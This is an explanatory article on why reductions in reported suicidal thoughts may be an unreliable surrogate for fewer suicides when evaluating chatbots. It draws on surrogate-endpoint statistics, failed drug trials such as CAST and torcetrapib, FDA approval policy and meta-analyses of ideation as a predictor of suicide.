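Suicidal thoughts fall by 40%, but suicides rise by about 20%. The fall in suicidal thoughts alone would prevent 36 deaths per 100,000 people, but the extra risk among people without suicidal thoughts causes 75. Although that extra risk is small for each person, it applies to 94% of people.

Researchers would be far more likely to notice the benefit than the harm. A trial with about 1,400 participants would have an 80% chance of detecting the fall in suicidal thoughts, but would record about three deaths. A trial would need about 430,000 participants to have the same chance of detecting the rise in deaths.

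The surrogate can also mislead when there is no hidden harm. Suppose the chatbot has no effect on anyone's thoughts or risk, but makes people less willing to admit to suicidal thoughts, perhaps because they have learned that mentioning suicide ends the conversation. 10% of people still have such thoughts, but only 6% now report them. The other 4% are counted in the group that reports none, though their risk is still 1%. Reported ideation falls by 40%, as before, but deaths do not change. A chatbot that made people more willing to admit to suicidal thoughts would seem to cause them.

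The chatbot might instead relieve only the people who were in little danger. The 1% risk is an average, and the group could include 4,000 people with fleeting thoughts and a risk of 0.1%, and 6,000 people with a risk of 1.6%. If the chatbot helps only the 4,000, ideation again falls by 40% and deaths stay the same. The table compares these cases for groups of 100,000 people.

| Case | People reporting ideation | Deaths among them | Deaths among everyone else | Total deaths |
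|---|---|---|---|---|
| No chatbot | 10,000 | 100 | 90 | 190 |
| Chatbot, Prentice's criterion holds | 6,000 | 60 | 94 | 154 |
| Chatbot raises risk among people without ideation | 6,000 | 60 | 169 | 229 |
| Chatbot makes people admit ideation less often | 6,000 | 60 | 130 | 190 |
| Chatbot relieves only low-risk ideation | 6,000 | 96 | 94 | 190 |

A study that measured only reported ideation would get the same result in all four chatbot rows.

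Statisticians have worked out conditions that exclude the paradox. *Meta-Analysis of High-Dimensional Surrogate Markers* (2026) lists three that are together sufficient. Let higher values of the surrogate S and the final outcome T be better, and let the superscripts 1 and 0 mark treated and untreated people. First, a better surrogate must go with a better outcome within each group. Second, the treatment must not make the surrogate worse at any point on its scale, so that P(S¹ > s) ≥ P(S⁰ > s) for every s. Third, among people with the same surrogate value, treated people must do at least as well as untreated people:

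P(T¹ > t | S¹ = s) ≥ P(T⁰ > t | S⁰ = s)

The third condition is weaker than Prentice's criterion, which requires the two sides to be equal. It allows a treatment to have extra benefits that the surrogate doesn't capture, but not extra harms. It therefore guarantees only that the treatment does not increase deaths, and doesn't establish how many it prevents. The last three rows of the table violate this condition. In the third row, for example, survival among people without suicidal thoughts falls from 99.9% to 99.82%.

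To check the third condition directly, researchers need to know how many people died at each level of the surrogate, with and without the treatment. *Novel Criteria to Exclude the Surrogate Paradox and Their Optimalities* (2016) gives alternative conditions that can in principle be tested because they involve only observed data, though a convincing test for suicide would still require data on a great many deaths.

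### Combining several surrogates

If one surrogate misses some of the ways in which a treatment affects people, researchers can measure several. Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025), in *The Surrogate Index*, show how to combine them using two sets of data. One is an experiment that records the treatment and the surrogates, but not the final outcome. The other records the surrogates and the final outcome, but not the treatment. From the second, researchers estimate the surrogate index, which is the average final outcome among people with given surrogates S and background characteristics X:

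index(s, x) = E[T | S = s, X = x]

Researchers then calculate the index for everyone in the experiment. The estimated effect on the final outcome is the treated group's average index minus the untreated group's.

For chatbots, the experiment could be a company's randomised comparison, and the other dataset could be a health survey linked to death records. In the paradox example, an index based on suicidal thoughts alone would predict 154 deaths per 100,000 instead of 229. Suppose the extra deaths all come from isolation: the chatbot isolates an additional 20% of people without suicidal thoughts, and isolation adds 0.4 percentage points to their risk. An index that also included isolation would correctly predict 229, but it would still miss any harm that came through something nobody had measured.

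Athey and colleagues tested the method on a job training programme in California. They set aside the long-term results from one site, Riverside, and predicted them using data from three others. Their estimate, based on six quarters of data on employment, earnings and welfare, was close to the programme's actual effect on employment over nine years, and it was more precise than the estimate from the full nine years of results.

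The method depends on three assumptions. The first is that the experiment compares similar people, which random assignment ensures. The second, surrogacy, is Prentice's criterion applied to all the surrogates together. It can fail even if the treatment works only through the surrogates, because an unmeasured trait such as impulsiveness may affect both the surrogates and the risk of death. The third, comparability, is that people with the same surrogates and background have the same average outcome in both datasets. This would be doubtful if interviewers collected one dataset and a chatbot collected the other, since people may answer the same question about suicide differently.

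Nobody can test these assumptions with the two datasets alone, because neither contains both the treatment and the final outcome. Athey and colleagues could check them for job training only because they had the full results. They propose building a library of indices that have matched long-term results across several studies. A library for suicide would need treatments with known effects on deaths.

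Job training is also an easier case, because employment in the first six quarters is part of employment over nine years. Technology companies often rely on a similar overlap. *Evaluating for the long term* (2026), a report on industry practice, describes the "autosurrogate", in which a company estimates the long-run effect on a metric from the short-run effect on the same metric, sometimes multiplied by a conversion factor. This may work well for how often people use a product, but a death has no early part to observe.

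### From one treatment to another

Under Prentice's definition, a measure is a surrogate only for the particular treatments being compared. He thought that blood pressure might stand in for heart disease in a trial of blood pressure drugs, but probably not in a trial of cholesterol drugs. Smoking might be a good surrogate for lung cancer when researchers compare anti-smoking programmes, but it would be useless for testing a drug that prevents cancer in smokers. Freedman and colleagues allowed a surrogate to be used for other treatments that affect the disease through the same pathway.

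A surrogate that predicts the outcome in one study may not predict it in another, even with the same treatment, if the patients or their later care differ. *Post-Progression Treatment Regimes and the Limits of Cross-Trial Survival Transport* (2026) constructs an example in which a cancer drug always has the same effect on progression, but patients then receive different treatments. The hazard ratio for death in one subgroup is 0.97, 1.24 or 1.52, depending on those later treatments. Pooling trials from different periods therefore "mixes biology with policy". *A Functional-Class Meta-Analytic Framework for Quantifying Surrogate Resilience* (2026) also calls it unrealistic to assume that the relationship between surrogate and outcome stays the same in a new study, and proposes a method that lets it vary.

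Psychiatric drugs and chatbots differ greatly in these ways. Someone in a drug trial usually sees a clinician regularly, and the clinician may notice that they are getting worse even if their questionnaire answers improve. A chatbot user may have nobody to notice this. Unlike a drug, a chatbot can also persuade someone to call a relative or to keep their plans secret, and it can change how they describe their feelings. So even if drug trials established that a drop in suicidal thoughts reliably predicts a drop in suicides, the same drop among chatbot users might mean fewer deaths, more deaths or no change.

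Evidence from one chatbot would be a better guide to another. Prentice thought a surrogate validated for one mammography programme might work for other versions of the same programme. Similarly, a surrogate validated for a chatbot might still work after a minor change to the chatbot's wording. This assumption would be less safe if a new version remembered past conversations or kept people talking for longer, because either change could affect users' sleep, friendships or willingness to seek help without changing their answers about suicidal thoughts.

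## Surrogates that misled medicine, and some that did not

There was a sensible argument for using encainide and flecainide, the two heart drugs that produced the surrogate paradox. After a heart attack, people with extra, irregular heartbeats are more likely to die suddenly than people without them. The drugs suppress those beats, so they seemed likely to prevent sudden deaths. Many surrogates in medicine have arguments about as good as this one, and it took trials large enough to count deaths or other serious events to show which ones were reliable.

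### Three treatments that increased deaths

The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) began enrolling heart attack patients in 1987, and its design favoured the surrogate. Doctors first tried the drugs openly on each patient to find those who responded. A response meant that a drug suppressed 80–90% of the patient's irregular beats, according to 2 Minute Medicine's *The CAST trial*. Only patients who responded were randomly assigned to a drug or a placebo.

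The organisers stopped testing both drugs in April 1989 because too many of the patients taking them had died. NEJM Journal Watch's *Final Report CAST Study* (1991) gives the count after an average of ten months: 63 deaths among 755 patients on the drugs (8.3%) and 26 among 743 on placebo (3.5%). That is 89 deaths in all, and by the earlier formula 65 are enough to detect a doubling. Veeva's *Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST)* records that the researchers went on testing a third drug, moricizine, until August 1991, when they stopped because of excess deaths there too.

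A surrogate closer to death would not have revealed the problem, because repeat heart attacks, heart failure, fainting and other non-fatal events were about equally common in the two groups. A doctor treating a single patient would also have had little chance of noticing it. The patient's heartbeat had become more regular, and a later death would not have been surprising, since some people die in the months after a heart attack whatever they take.

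Torcetrapib improved two surrogates, but deaths still rose. People with low levels of HDL cholesterol have more heart attacks, even if a statin has already reduced their LDL cholesterol, the kind that builds up in artery walls. In theory, according to NEJM Journal Watch, raising HDL should prevent some of those heart attacks. The ILLUMINATE trial randomly assigned 15,067 people at high risk of heart disease to take torcetrapib or a placebo on top of a statin. After a year, HDL had risen by 72% in the torcetrapib group and LDL had fallen by 25%.

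The trial was due to last four and a half years, but the organisers ended it after a median follow-up of 550 days. The American College of Cardiology's *Investigation of Lipid Level Management to Understand its Impact in Atherosclerotic Events* (2010) reports that 6.2% of the torcetrapib group had a major cardiovascular event, compared with 5.0% of the placebo group. The hazard ratio for death from any cause was 1.58 (95% confidence interval 1.14 to 2.19). The torcetrapib group had 49 deaths from heart and circulatory disease, compared with 35 in the placebo group, and 40 deaths from other causes, compared with 20.

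Nobody knows why torcetrapib increased deaths. It raised systolic blood pressure by about 5 mm Hg, but that may not explain the deaths, because the patients whose blood pressure rose most had a lower death rate than the others. The investigators also suspected the hormone aldosterone, which increased. A surrogate index combining HDL and LDL would have predicted a substantial benefit, and adding blood pressure to it might not have corrected the error. An earlier study did hint at the problem, because it found that torcetrapib changed cholesterol as expected but did not slow the build-up of disease in the arteries.

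The third case, the ACCORD trial, tested a blood sugar target instead of a single drug. People with type 2 diabetes have high blood sugar and a high risk of heart disease, and most specialists expected that bringing their blood sugar close to normal would help a little or, at worst, do nothing. Doctors usually track blood sugar with glycated haemoglobin, which reflects the average level over the previous few months. European Society of Hypertension's *Hypertension 2008* reports that investigators randomly assigned 10,251 patients to a glycated haemoglobin target below 6.0% or to one between 7.0% and 7.9%. The first group took combinations of several drugs, often including insulin, and reached near-normal levels.

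Over three and a half years, 257 patients in the intensive group died and 203 in the standard group, or about 5% and 4%. The evidence of harm is weaker than in CAST, with a hazard ratio of 1.22 and a confidence interval of 1.01 to 1.46. With 460 deaths, an increase has to be about 20% to be statistically significant, so this result was barely significant and may well overstate the harm. *Nine-Year Effects of 3.7 Years of Intensive Glycemic Control on Cardiovascular Outcomes* found no difference in deaths from any cause after a median of 8.8 years, though deaths from cardiovascular disease were still 20% higher in the intensive group. Intensive treatment may not have increased deaths by as much as a fifth, but there is no sign that it reduced them, as people had hoped it would.

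### A cancer drug that delayed progression

Surrogates more often mislead by improving when patients get no real benefit. In 2008 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved Avastin for breast cancer that had spread, based on a trial called E2100. Median progression-free survival, the time before a patient's cancer grew or she died, was 5.5 months longer with Avastin and chemotherapy than with chemotherapy alone (hazard ratio 0.48). Women whose tumours grew more slowly could reasonably be expected to live longer.

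The FDA used accelerated approval, which lets patients have a drug because of its effect on a surrogate while the manufacturer runs further trials. Those trials showed much shorter delays. *Regulatory Decision to Withdraw Avastin (bevacizumab) First-line Metastatic Breast Cancer Indication* (Pazdur, 2010) gives median delays of 0.9 months in one trial and of 1.2 and 2.9 months in the two parts of another. These delays were statistically significant, but none of the four breast cancer trials found a statistically significant improvement in survival. Between 0.8% and 1.2% of patients in the trials died from the drug's side effects.

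Researchers later pooled data on 2,447 patients from three of the trials. Avastin reduced the rate of progression or death by 36%, but the hazard ratio for death alone was 0.97 (confidence interval 0.86 to 1.08). Median survival was 26.7 months with Avastin and 26.4 without it. Progression had been an excellent surrogate for survival in the ovarian cancer trials that Buyse and colleagues analysed, but it failed here, so a surrogate that works for one cancer and one kind of drug may not work for another.

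E2100 probably also overstated the delay. The investigators stopped it early, after 65% of the planned events, and Pazdur, who ran the FDA's cancer drug office, thought the result might be a "random high". Small studies with significant results tend to exaggerate effects in the same way.

Many patients and relatives told the FDA that Avastin had helped. Pazdur accepted that some of them might be right, but the trials could not show that some patients benefited or how to identify them in advance. Because every patient took Avastin alongside chemotherapy, none could know which drug had helped. Users who credit a chatbot with keeping them alive are in a similar position if they also had friends, medication or a therapist.

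The FDA revoked the approval in November 2011, as PBS NewsHour's *FDA Revokes Avastin Approval* (2011) reported. European regulators looked at the same trials and kept their approval. The disagreement was partly about whether delaying tumour growth is worthwhile even if it does not lengthen life. Suicidal thoughts raise a similar question. They are painful and worth relieving whether or not the relief prevents any deaths, but showing that a chatbot relieves them does not show that it saves lives.

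### Why the surrogates failed

Fleming and DeMets (1996), in *Surrogate End Points in Clinical Trials*, sorted failures like these by cause. The simplest is that the surrogate is not on the causal path to the final outcome. For example, irregular heartbeats might be a sign of a badly scarred heart, and the scarring might cause the deaths. If so, suppressing the irregular beats would not change the number of deaths.

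A disease can also kill in several ways, only one of which involves the surrogate. A treatment that blocks only that one helps less than the change in the surrogate suggests. This may partly explain what happened with Avastin, since scans of tumours don't show everything that determines how long a patient lives.

A surrogate can also fail to show a real benefit, because some treatments work without changing the surrogate. A chatbot that persuaded people to tell a relative how they felt might prevent deaths without reducing suicidal thoughts. An evaluator who measured only suicidal thoughts would then reject a chatbot that saves lives.

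Finally, the treatment may have effects unrelated to the disease process. This is the most dangerous possibility, and something like it must have happened in CAST and ILLUMINATE, because deaths rose in both trials. If a surrogate is merely off the causal path, improving it leaves the number of deaths unchanged. For deaths to rise, the treatment has to kill people in some way the surrogate doesn't reflect. Non-cardiovascular deaths doubled with torcetrapib, which fits this explanation, though the numbers are small.

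ACCORD is harder to classify. Patients in the intensive group more often had episodes of low blood sugar that required someone's help, and more of them gained over 10 kg. Average blood sugar can improve while a patient has dangerous lows, so these episodes could partly explain the group's higher death rate, but the trial did not establish that. It does illustrate a risk of treating a surrogate as a target. Lowering blood sugar further took more drugs at higher intensity, and each had its own side effects. A developer that repeatedly retrained a chatbot to reduce one measure of risk could also create side effects that the measure does not capture.

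DeMets adds in *Role of Surrogate Outcome Measures in Clinical Trials* that a surrogate may correlate with one final outcome but not with others. Lowering blood sugar helps protect the eyes and kidneys of people with diabetes, so ACCORD does not show that blood sugar is a useless measure.

### Surrogates that earned trust

Blood pressure probably has the best record of any surrogate. *Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial reports (CONSORT-Surrogate)*, by Manyara, Davies and colleagues (2024), describes a meta-analysis of 123 trials of blood pressure drugs with 613,815 participants. The more a drug lowered systolic blood pressure, the more it reduced strokes, heart failure, major cardiovascular events and deaths from any cause, but the reductions in particular diseases differed between classes of drug. An evaluator needs this kind of trial-level association, and here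 it held across a very large number of events.

LDL cholesterol became an accepted surrogate in a similar way, after several large statin trials in the 1990s counted heart attacks and deaths directly and found fewer of both. A single trial, such as the one Freedman and colleagues analysed, had not been enough. According to *Strengthening the FDA's Accelerated Approval Pathway* (Kaltenboeck, Ollendorf and Emond, 2026), the FDA now accepts lower LDL as sufficient evidence for full approval of a drug. Yet torcetrapib lowered LDL by a quarter and increased heart attacks and other cardiovascular events. The statin trials show what usually happens when a drug lowers LDL, but they cannot rule out that a new drug also does something harmful.

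HIV viral load, the amount of virus in the blood, had an advantage as a surrogate because the virus causes the disease. Every path from HIV infection to AIDS begins with the virus, so a drug that suppresses it acts on all of them. CD4 counts measure a later step in the disease and capture less of a drug's effect. Doctors also saw the final outcome change quickly, as AIDS deaths fell steeply in the late 1990s among patients who could get drug combinations that suppressed the virus.

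Suicide research has neither advantage, because suicide has no single cause comparable to a virus, and deaths from it are too rare for researchers to gather evidence like that for blood pressure.

### How much surrogates exaggerate

In *Comparison of treatment effect sizes associated with surrogate and final patient relevant outcomes*, Ciani and colleagues (2013) compared 84 randomised trials that used a surrogate as their main measure with 101 that used an outcome of direct importance to patients. Six leading medical journals published the trials in 2005 and 2006. On average, treatments cut the odds of a bad result by about half in the surrogate trials (odds ratio 0.51) and by about a quarter in the others (0.76). The gap remained after Ciani and colleagues adjusted for differences between the trials.

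These were different trials of different treatments, so the result can't be used as a conversion factor, for example by halving a 40% fall in suicidal thoughts to predict 20% fewer suicides. Trial size could also explain part of the gap. The median surrogate trial had 371 participants and the median trial of final outcomes had 741, and small trials are more likely to reach publication with exaggerated effects. But some gap would be expected even with valid surrogates. DeMets, Psaty and Fleming point out in *When Can Intermediate Outcomes Be Used as Surrogate Outcomes?* that an outcome such as survival often depends on many factors, which dilutes the effect of a treatment that changes only some of them.

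Wallach and colleagues (2018) attempted a closer comparison in *Comparison of treatment effect sizes from pivotal and postapproval trials*, setting the surrogate-based trials behind FDA approvals against trials run after approval. The surrogate trials again reported larger effects, but only three of the later trials measured an outcome that matters directly to patients, and even those probably did not test exactly the same treatment against the same alternative. The small number is also worrying because it suggests that researchers often don't check whether a benefit on a surrogate carries over to patients.

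Researchers have checked surrogates most in cancer, with mixed results. Manyara and colleagues cite a systematic review in which 52% of surrogates had a trial-level correlation with overall survival of 0.7 or less. At 0.7, the effect on the surrogate accounts for about half of the variation in the effect on survival. Only 23% had a correlation of 0.85 or more.

### What regulators and journals ask for

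US regulators distinguish between validated surrogates, which can support full approval, and surrogates that are only "reasonably likely" to predict a benefit, which can support accelerated approval. Accelerated approval grew out of the HIV crisis, when patients were dying while trials continued. It covers only serious conditions with few treatments.

Patients have benefited from accelerated approval. Kaltenboeck and colleagues cite an estimate that early access to cancer drugs had added 263,000 years of life among 911,000 patients by 2022, an average of about three and a half months each. They also report that half of the accelerated approvals between 1992 and 2021 became full approvals, in a median of 3.2 years. But confirmation is often slow. In 2022 federal inspectors found that, for 35 of 104 drugs with incomplete confirmatory trials, the trials had missed their original completion dates.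 The FDA also gave accelerated approval to the Alzheimer's drug Aduhelm in 2021, on evidence so doubtful that three of the agency's advisers resigned.

Congress tightened the rules for accelerated approval in late 2022. The FDA can now require a confirmatory trial to be under way before it approves a drug, and it can withdraw an approval more quickly. A comparable rule for chatbots might let a company release a version that reduced suicidal thoughts, on condition that it then counted deaths. That would be much harder than in a cancer trial, where many patients die within a few years, because a chatbot study would need millions of person-years.

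The FDA's draft guidance *Approaches to Assessment of Overall Survival in Oncology Clinical Trials* (2025) recommends that every randomised cancer trial include a plan, fixed in advance, for checking whether the drug shortens life, even when survival is not the trial's main measure. It cites several drugs that shrank tumours or delayed progression but seemed to reduce survival because of their toxicity. It also recommends that researchers keep following patients who stop treatment. A chatbot study would likewise need to follow people who stop using the chatbot, since they may be the ones it harmed.

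Recent FDA policy on surrogates is mixed. A 2026 draft guidance describes final outcomes as preferable "when feasible" and surrogates as an alternative. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Issues Revised Draft Guidance on Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness* (2026) describes this as a possible shift in the agency's thinking on accelerated approval. But FDA's *Oncology Center of Excellence Guidance Documents* lists a January 2026 draft on using traces of remaining cancer cells as a surrogate in multiple myeloma, a blood cancer.

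Readers of medical journals may also not realise that a trial measured a surrogate. Of 109 trials from 2005 and 2006 that used a surrogate as the main measure, only 37 discussed whether it was valid. Manyara and colleagues developed an 11-item reporting checklist, under which researchers should name the surrogate and the final outcome it replaces, give the evidence connecting them, and say whether the trial was large and long enough to detect harms. Researchers who combine a surrogate with other outcomes in one measure should report each component separately. That would solve the difficulty with Waymo's combined count of serious and fatal crashes.

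Researchers should also report whether they told participants that the trial would measure a surrogate. Manyara and colleagues could not find a published trial report that did this well, so they adapted an example from a trial protocol.

### The test before accepting a surrogate

In practice, testing a surrogate starts with randomised trials that measured both the surrogate and the final outcome. The two must be strongly associated at both the individual level and the trial level. Parathyroid hormone, which some kidney disease trials have used as a surrogate, does not meet this requirement. Patients with very high levels die more often, but Manyara and colleagues consider this evidence inadequate because it doesn't show what happens when a treatment lowers the level.

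The improvement in a surrogate also has to be large enough to reliably predict a benefit. Statisticians call the smallest such improvement the surrogate threshold effect. As an invented example, suppose past trials imply that a treatment that cuts suicidal thoughts by 20% will have an effect on suicides between a 25% fall and a 10% rise, while one that cuts suicidal thoughts by 50% will reduce suicides by between 5% and 45%. The threshold then lies between 20% and 50%, so a trial that found a 20% fall in suicidal thoughts would not be good evidence that the treatment prevents suicides.

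The last requirement is that the evidence comes from similar treatments and patients. Despite the 123 drug trials, Manyara and colleagues want more evidence before anyone assumes that lowering blood pressure through renal denervation, a procedure that disables nerves near the kidneys, prevents heart attacks and deaths.

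## How well suicidal thoughts and attempts predict suicide

In data on millions of people, those who report suicidal thoughts are roughly three or four times as likely to die by suicide as those who do not. But most people who die by suicide had reported no such thoughts when assessed, and very few of those who report them die by suicide.

### How researchers measure suicidal thoughts

The quickest method is to ask a single question. Glasner and colleagues used the last item of the PHQ-9, a nine-item depression questionnaire, which is about thoughts of death or self-harm. Its four answers range from "not at all" to "nearly every day", so someone who wishes every day to be dead but would never act on it scores higher than someone who first thought of suicide yesterday and made a plan that day.

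Longer self-report scales cover several aspects of suicidal thoughts, such as their intensity and duration, and combine the answers into a score. The Columbia Suicide Severity Rating Scale, which clinicians and researchers use widely, also separates thoughts from behaviour. It grades the severity of thoughts from 1, a wish to be dead, to 5, an intention to carry out a specific plan. Other questions cover how long the thoughts last, how well the person can control them and what holds the person back. The behaviour section includes preparations and abandoned attempts as well as actual attempts. The scale is much more informative than a single question, but researchers use different versions and cutoffs, which makes their results hard to compare.

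All of these methods depend on people admitting to their thoughts. Across 94 studies, *Disclosure of suicidal ideation and behaviours* (2023) found that about 46% of people who had been suicidal had told anyone, and the share was lower still among those who died by suicide. Rodriguez, Bandel and colleagues (2024), in *Predictors and patterns of suicidal ideation disclosures among American adults*, found that 76% had, perhaps partly because they asked about people's whole lives, which allowed more time for telling someone. Their survey also could not include people who would not admit to suicidal thoughts in a survey. *Characteristics Associated with Non-Disclosure of Suicidal Ideation in Adults* found that people who keep quiet are more likely to have few social contacts, and they might talk to a chatbot instead. The 2023 review did not test chatbots, but it found lower disclosure when people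 reported verbally than when they wrote online, which fits Freedenthal's suspicion that people are more open with chatbots.

Suicidal thoughts can also come and go between assessments. In *Digital phenotypes of real‐time suicidal ideation*, 54 people who had recently attempted suicide rated their suicidal thoughts on a phone four times a day for 28 days. About a third of their ratings differed from the previous one by at least a standard deviation, a large change over a few hours. Some young adults move from suicidal thoughts to suicidal behaviour within 12 hours, as Dobin and Brent (2026) report in *Which youth with suicidal ideation will go on*, a review of 52 studies. A monthly questionnaire could easily miss such an episode. Asking about the past two weeks covers more time but relies on memory, which is prone to bias (*Association Between Suicidal Ideation and Negative Affect*).

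A single answer can still predict risk for longer than these swings suggest. *Risk of Suicide Attempt and Suicide Death* (Simon, Coleman and colleagues, 2016) analysed 1.2 million PHQ questionnaires from about 510,000 outpatients in four US health systems. People who reported thoughts of death or self-harm still had a higher risk of suicide 18 months later. Over two years, about 1 in 500 of those who answered "nearly every day" died by suicide, compared with 1 in 2,500 of those who answered "not at all".

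### What 71 studies found

*Association between suicidal ideation and suicide* (McHugh, Corderoy and colleagues, 2019) combined 71 studies that recorded whether people had expressed suicidal ideation and whether they later died by suicide. The studies included 4,669,303 people, of whom 5,811 died by suicide. This table adds up the people from all the studies.

| | Died by suicide | Did not die by suicide | Total |
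|---|---|---|---|
| Expressed suicidal ideation | 2,082 | 125,034 | 127,116 |
| Did not express it | 3,729 | 4,538,458 | 4,542,187 |
| Total | 5,811 | 4,663,492 | 4,669,303 |

Suppose we treat ideation as a test for later suicide. The test would have flagged 2,082 of the 5,811 people who died by suicide, a sensitivity of 36%. It would have left unflagged 4,538,458 of the 4,663,492 people who did not die by suicide, a specificity of 97%. Of the 127,116 people it would have flagged, 2,082 died by suicide, a positive predictive value of 1.6%, so there would have been about 60 false alarms for every correct one.

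These totals are a poor summary of the evidence because more than 90% of the people came from two very large studies outside psychiatry. McHugh and colleagues therefore calculated each measure within each study and then averaged across studies, which gave a sensitivity of 41% (95% confidence interval 35 to 48) and a specificity of 86% (76 to 92). So in a typical study, about 59% of the people who died by suicide had not expressed suicidal ideation at the assessment, while about 14% of those who did not die by suicide had expressed it.

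The totals also make ideation look like a much stronger predictor of suicide than it is. The odds of suicide are the number of people who died by suicide divided by the number who did not, and the odds ratio is the odds for people with ideation divided by the odds for people without it. Because suicide is rare, this is close to the ratio of the two risks. The table gives an odds ratio of about 20, but much of that comes from mixing psychiatric patients with everyone else, since psychiatric patients more often have suicidal thoughts and more often kill themselves. Within studies, the average odds ratio was 3.41 (2.59 to 4.49).

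In the 29 studies that followed a group of people over time, the average positive predictive value was 1.7% over about nine years, meaning that 17 of every 1,000 people who expressed suicidal ideation died by suicide in that time. The other 42 studies cannot be used for this estimate because researchers started with people who had died and chose a comparison group, so the proportion of deaths depended on how many survivors they picked.

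The results varied widely between studies. The confidence interval of 2.59 to 4.49 is for the average odds ratio. The true odds ratio in a new setting might lie anywhere in the prediction interval, which runs from 0.42 to 28.1. Among the users of a particular chatbot, ideation could therefore be a very strong predictor of suicide, or it could be associated with a lower risk. The setting, length of follow-up and quality of the studies did not explain this variation. Structured questionnaires did no better than clinicians' own judgements. Their odds ratios were 2.38 and 3.72 respectively, though the difference could be due to chance.

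With a sensitivity of 41%, the assessments missed 59% of the people who later died by suicide. Some of these people probably developed suicidal thoughts later, since most of the studies assessed people once and then followed them for years. Others may have hidden their thoughts. Even a recent assessment can miss many deaths. In the data from Simon and colleagues, 78 people died by suicide within 30 days of completing the questionnaire, and 28 of them (36%) had answered "not at all". *Does Suicidal Ideation as Measured by the PHQ-9 Predict Suicide Among VA Patients?* (Louzon, Bossarte and colleagues, 2016) covered 391,492 US veterans. Of the 31 who died by suicide within 30 days, 19 (61%) had answered "not at all".

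One likely reason for the difference is that most patients in the first study had recently received a mental health diagnosis or treatment, whereas most of the veterans were at ordinary primary care appointments.

### Why ideation misses more deaths outside psychiatry

McHugh and colleagues found the same pattern across 71 studies. The sensitivity of suicidal ideation was 46% among current and former psychiatric patients, but 22% in the 13 studies from other settings, such as primary care, the military and the general population. Specificity was higher in those settings, at 96% compared with 81%. The researchers had expected ideation to be more sensitive outside psychiatry, because people there have fewer other risk factors that might confound the results.

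The reason is mostly arithmetic. Let q be the share of survivors who express ideation, and r the odds ratio. The odds of having expressed ideation are q/(1 − q) among survivors and r times as high among people who died, so

sensitivity = rq / (1 − q + rq)

In the psychiatric studies, q was about 19%. With an odds ratio of 3.41, the formula gives a sensitivity of 44%. In the other studies, q was about 4%, and the same odds ratio gives a sensitivity of 12%. When fewer people express suicidal thoughts, a smaller share of those who die will have expressed them, even if the odds ratio is the same.

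Suicidal thoughts may be a stronger sign outside psychiatry, which would help explain why the observed sensitivity was 22% and not 12%. McHugh and colleagues found similar odds ratios in the two settings, but Hubers, Moaddine and colleagues (2016), in *Suicidal ideation and subsequent completed suicide in both psychiatric and non-psychiatric populations*, found across 81 studies an odds ratio of 6.6 outside psychiatry and 3.5 among psychiatric patients. Even with an odds ratio of 6.6, however, the formula gives a sensitivity of only 22% when 4% of survivors express ideation.

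A psychiatric patient who denies suicidal thoughts may well be in more danger than a member of the public who reports them. Hubers and colleagues estimated that 0.23% of non-psychiatric participants with suicidal thoughts died by suicide within a year, compared with 0.41% of psychiatric patients without them. These estimates are uncertain, and their confidence intervals overlap.

The users of a general-purpose chatbot are probably closer to the non-psychiatric samples. At the US rate, 144 out of a million users would die by suicide in a year. With a sensitivity of 22% and a specificity of 96%, an assessment at the start of the year would find suicidal ideation in about 40,000 of the million, 32 of whom would die. The other 112 deaths would be among the 960,000 who reported no ideation. If a chatbot prevented every suicide among the 40,000 and had no effect on the others, deaths would fall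 by 22%. A small increase in risk among the 960,000 could cancel that out. A chatbot that talks to people every day may detect suicidal thoughts that a single assessment would miss, if it can recognise them.

In psychiatric services, suicidal thoughts are too common to identify who will die by suicide. *Clinical characteristics and suicidal ideation as predictors of suicide* (Hayward, Johnston and colleagues, 2025) reports suicidal ideation in 47% of 1,000 referrals to a Scottish service, and in 76% of the emergency referrals among them. Two people died by suicide during the care that followed the service's 3,045 referrals in that period. The researchers describe ideation as very weakly associated with suicide, but two deaths are far too few to show this. Their odds ratio was 6.07, with a confidence interval from 0.29 to 126.

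### Plans and past attempts

*Is suicidal behaviour a stronger predictor of later suicide than suicidal ideation?* compared the two predictors using 51 studies that had measured both. The odds ratio for later suicide was somewhat higher for suicidal behaviour than for ideation, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.14). The table compares these results with those of McHugh and colleagues.

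| Predictor of later suicide | Studies | Odds ratio (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Suicidal ideation | 51 | 3.11 (2.51 to 3.86) |
| Suicidal behaviour | the same 51 | 4.09 (3.05 to 5.49) |
| Wish to die | 2 | 3.01 (1.49 to 6.06) |
| Ideation of unspecified severity | 65 | 3.20 (2.41 to 4.29) |
| Suicide plans or threats | 4 | 8.51 (5.51 to 13.06) |

Checking for past attempts would also miss most people who die by suicide, because they die on their first attempt. It is unclear how much suicidal thoughts add to the prediction once a clinician knows about past attempts. Hubers and colleagues found 22 studies that tested suicidal thoughts alongside past attempts and other predictors. In 11 of them, suicidal thoughts still predicted suicide. But eight of the 22 did not report the size of the effect, and in seven of those eight it was not statistically significant, so an average of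 the published effects would have been too high.

Plans look like the strongest predictor in the table, though only four studies measured them. Plans also seem to predict attempts. In a US survey of 6,483 adolescents that Dobin and Brent describe, among those who had considered suicide, 61% of those who had made a plan went on to attempt it, compared with 20% of those who had not. The adolescents were recalling past events, and those who had made an attempt may have been more likely to remember planning it. Other studies in the review found that suicidal thoughts are also more likely to lead to an attempt if they last an hour or more or if the person cannot control them.

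The Columbia scale gives similar results. Each additional point of severity is associated with 46% higher odds of a later non-fatal attempt, so someone at the top of the five-point scale has about 4.5 times the odds of someone at the bottom. People with a past attempt have 2.8 times the odds of those without one. Far less is known about deaths, because only two studies have tested how well the scale predicts them. In a Swedish study of 18,684 adults, those with past suicidal behaviour recorded on the scale died by suicide at 2.6 times the rate of those without. An American study of 92,643 adults also found a link.

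Measuring plans separately in a chatbot study would help distinguish a passing wish from immediate danger, but because plans are rarer than thoughts, they would identify even fewer of the people who later die. About 1.8% of American adults make a suicide plan in a given year. If the odds ratio of 8.51 applied to them, then by the formula above, only about 13% of the people who died would have reported a plan. Young people, too, often deny suicidal thoughts before an attempt. Dobin and Brent cite a study of US soldiers in which 67.5% of those who attempted suicide had denied suicidal thoughts at their last assessment.

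### What ideation is still good for

McHugh and colleagues still think clinicians should ask about suicidal thoughts, because people who express them are communicating distress, which deserves care whether or not it predicts a death. Asking also seems to be safe. In one trial, high-risk students who had answered questions about suicide reported less distress and fewer suicidal thoughts than similar students who had not been asked.

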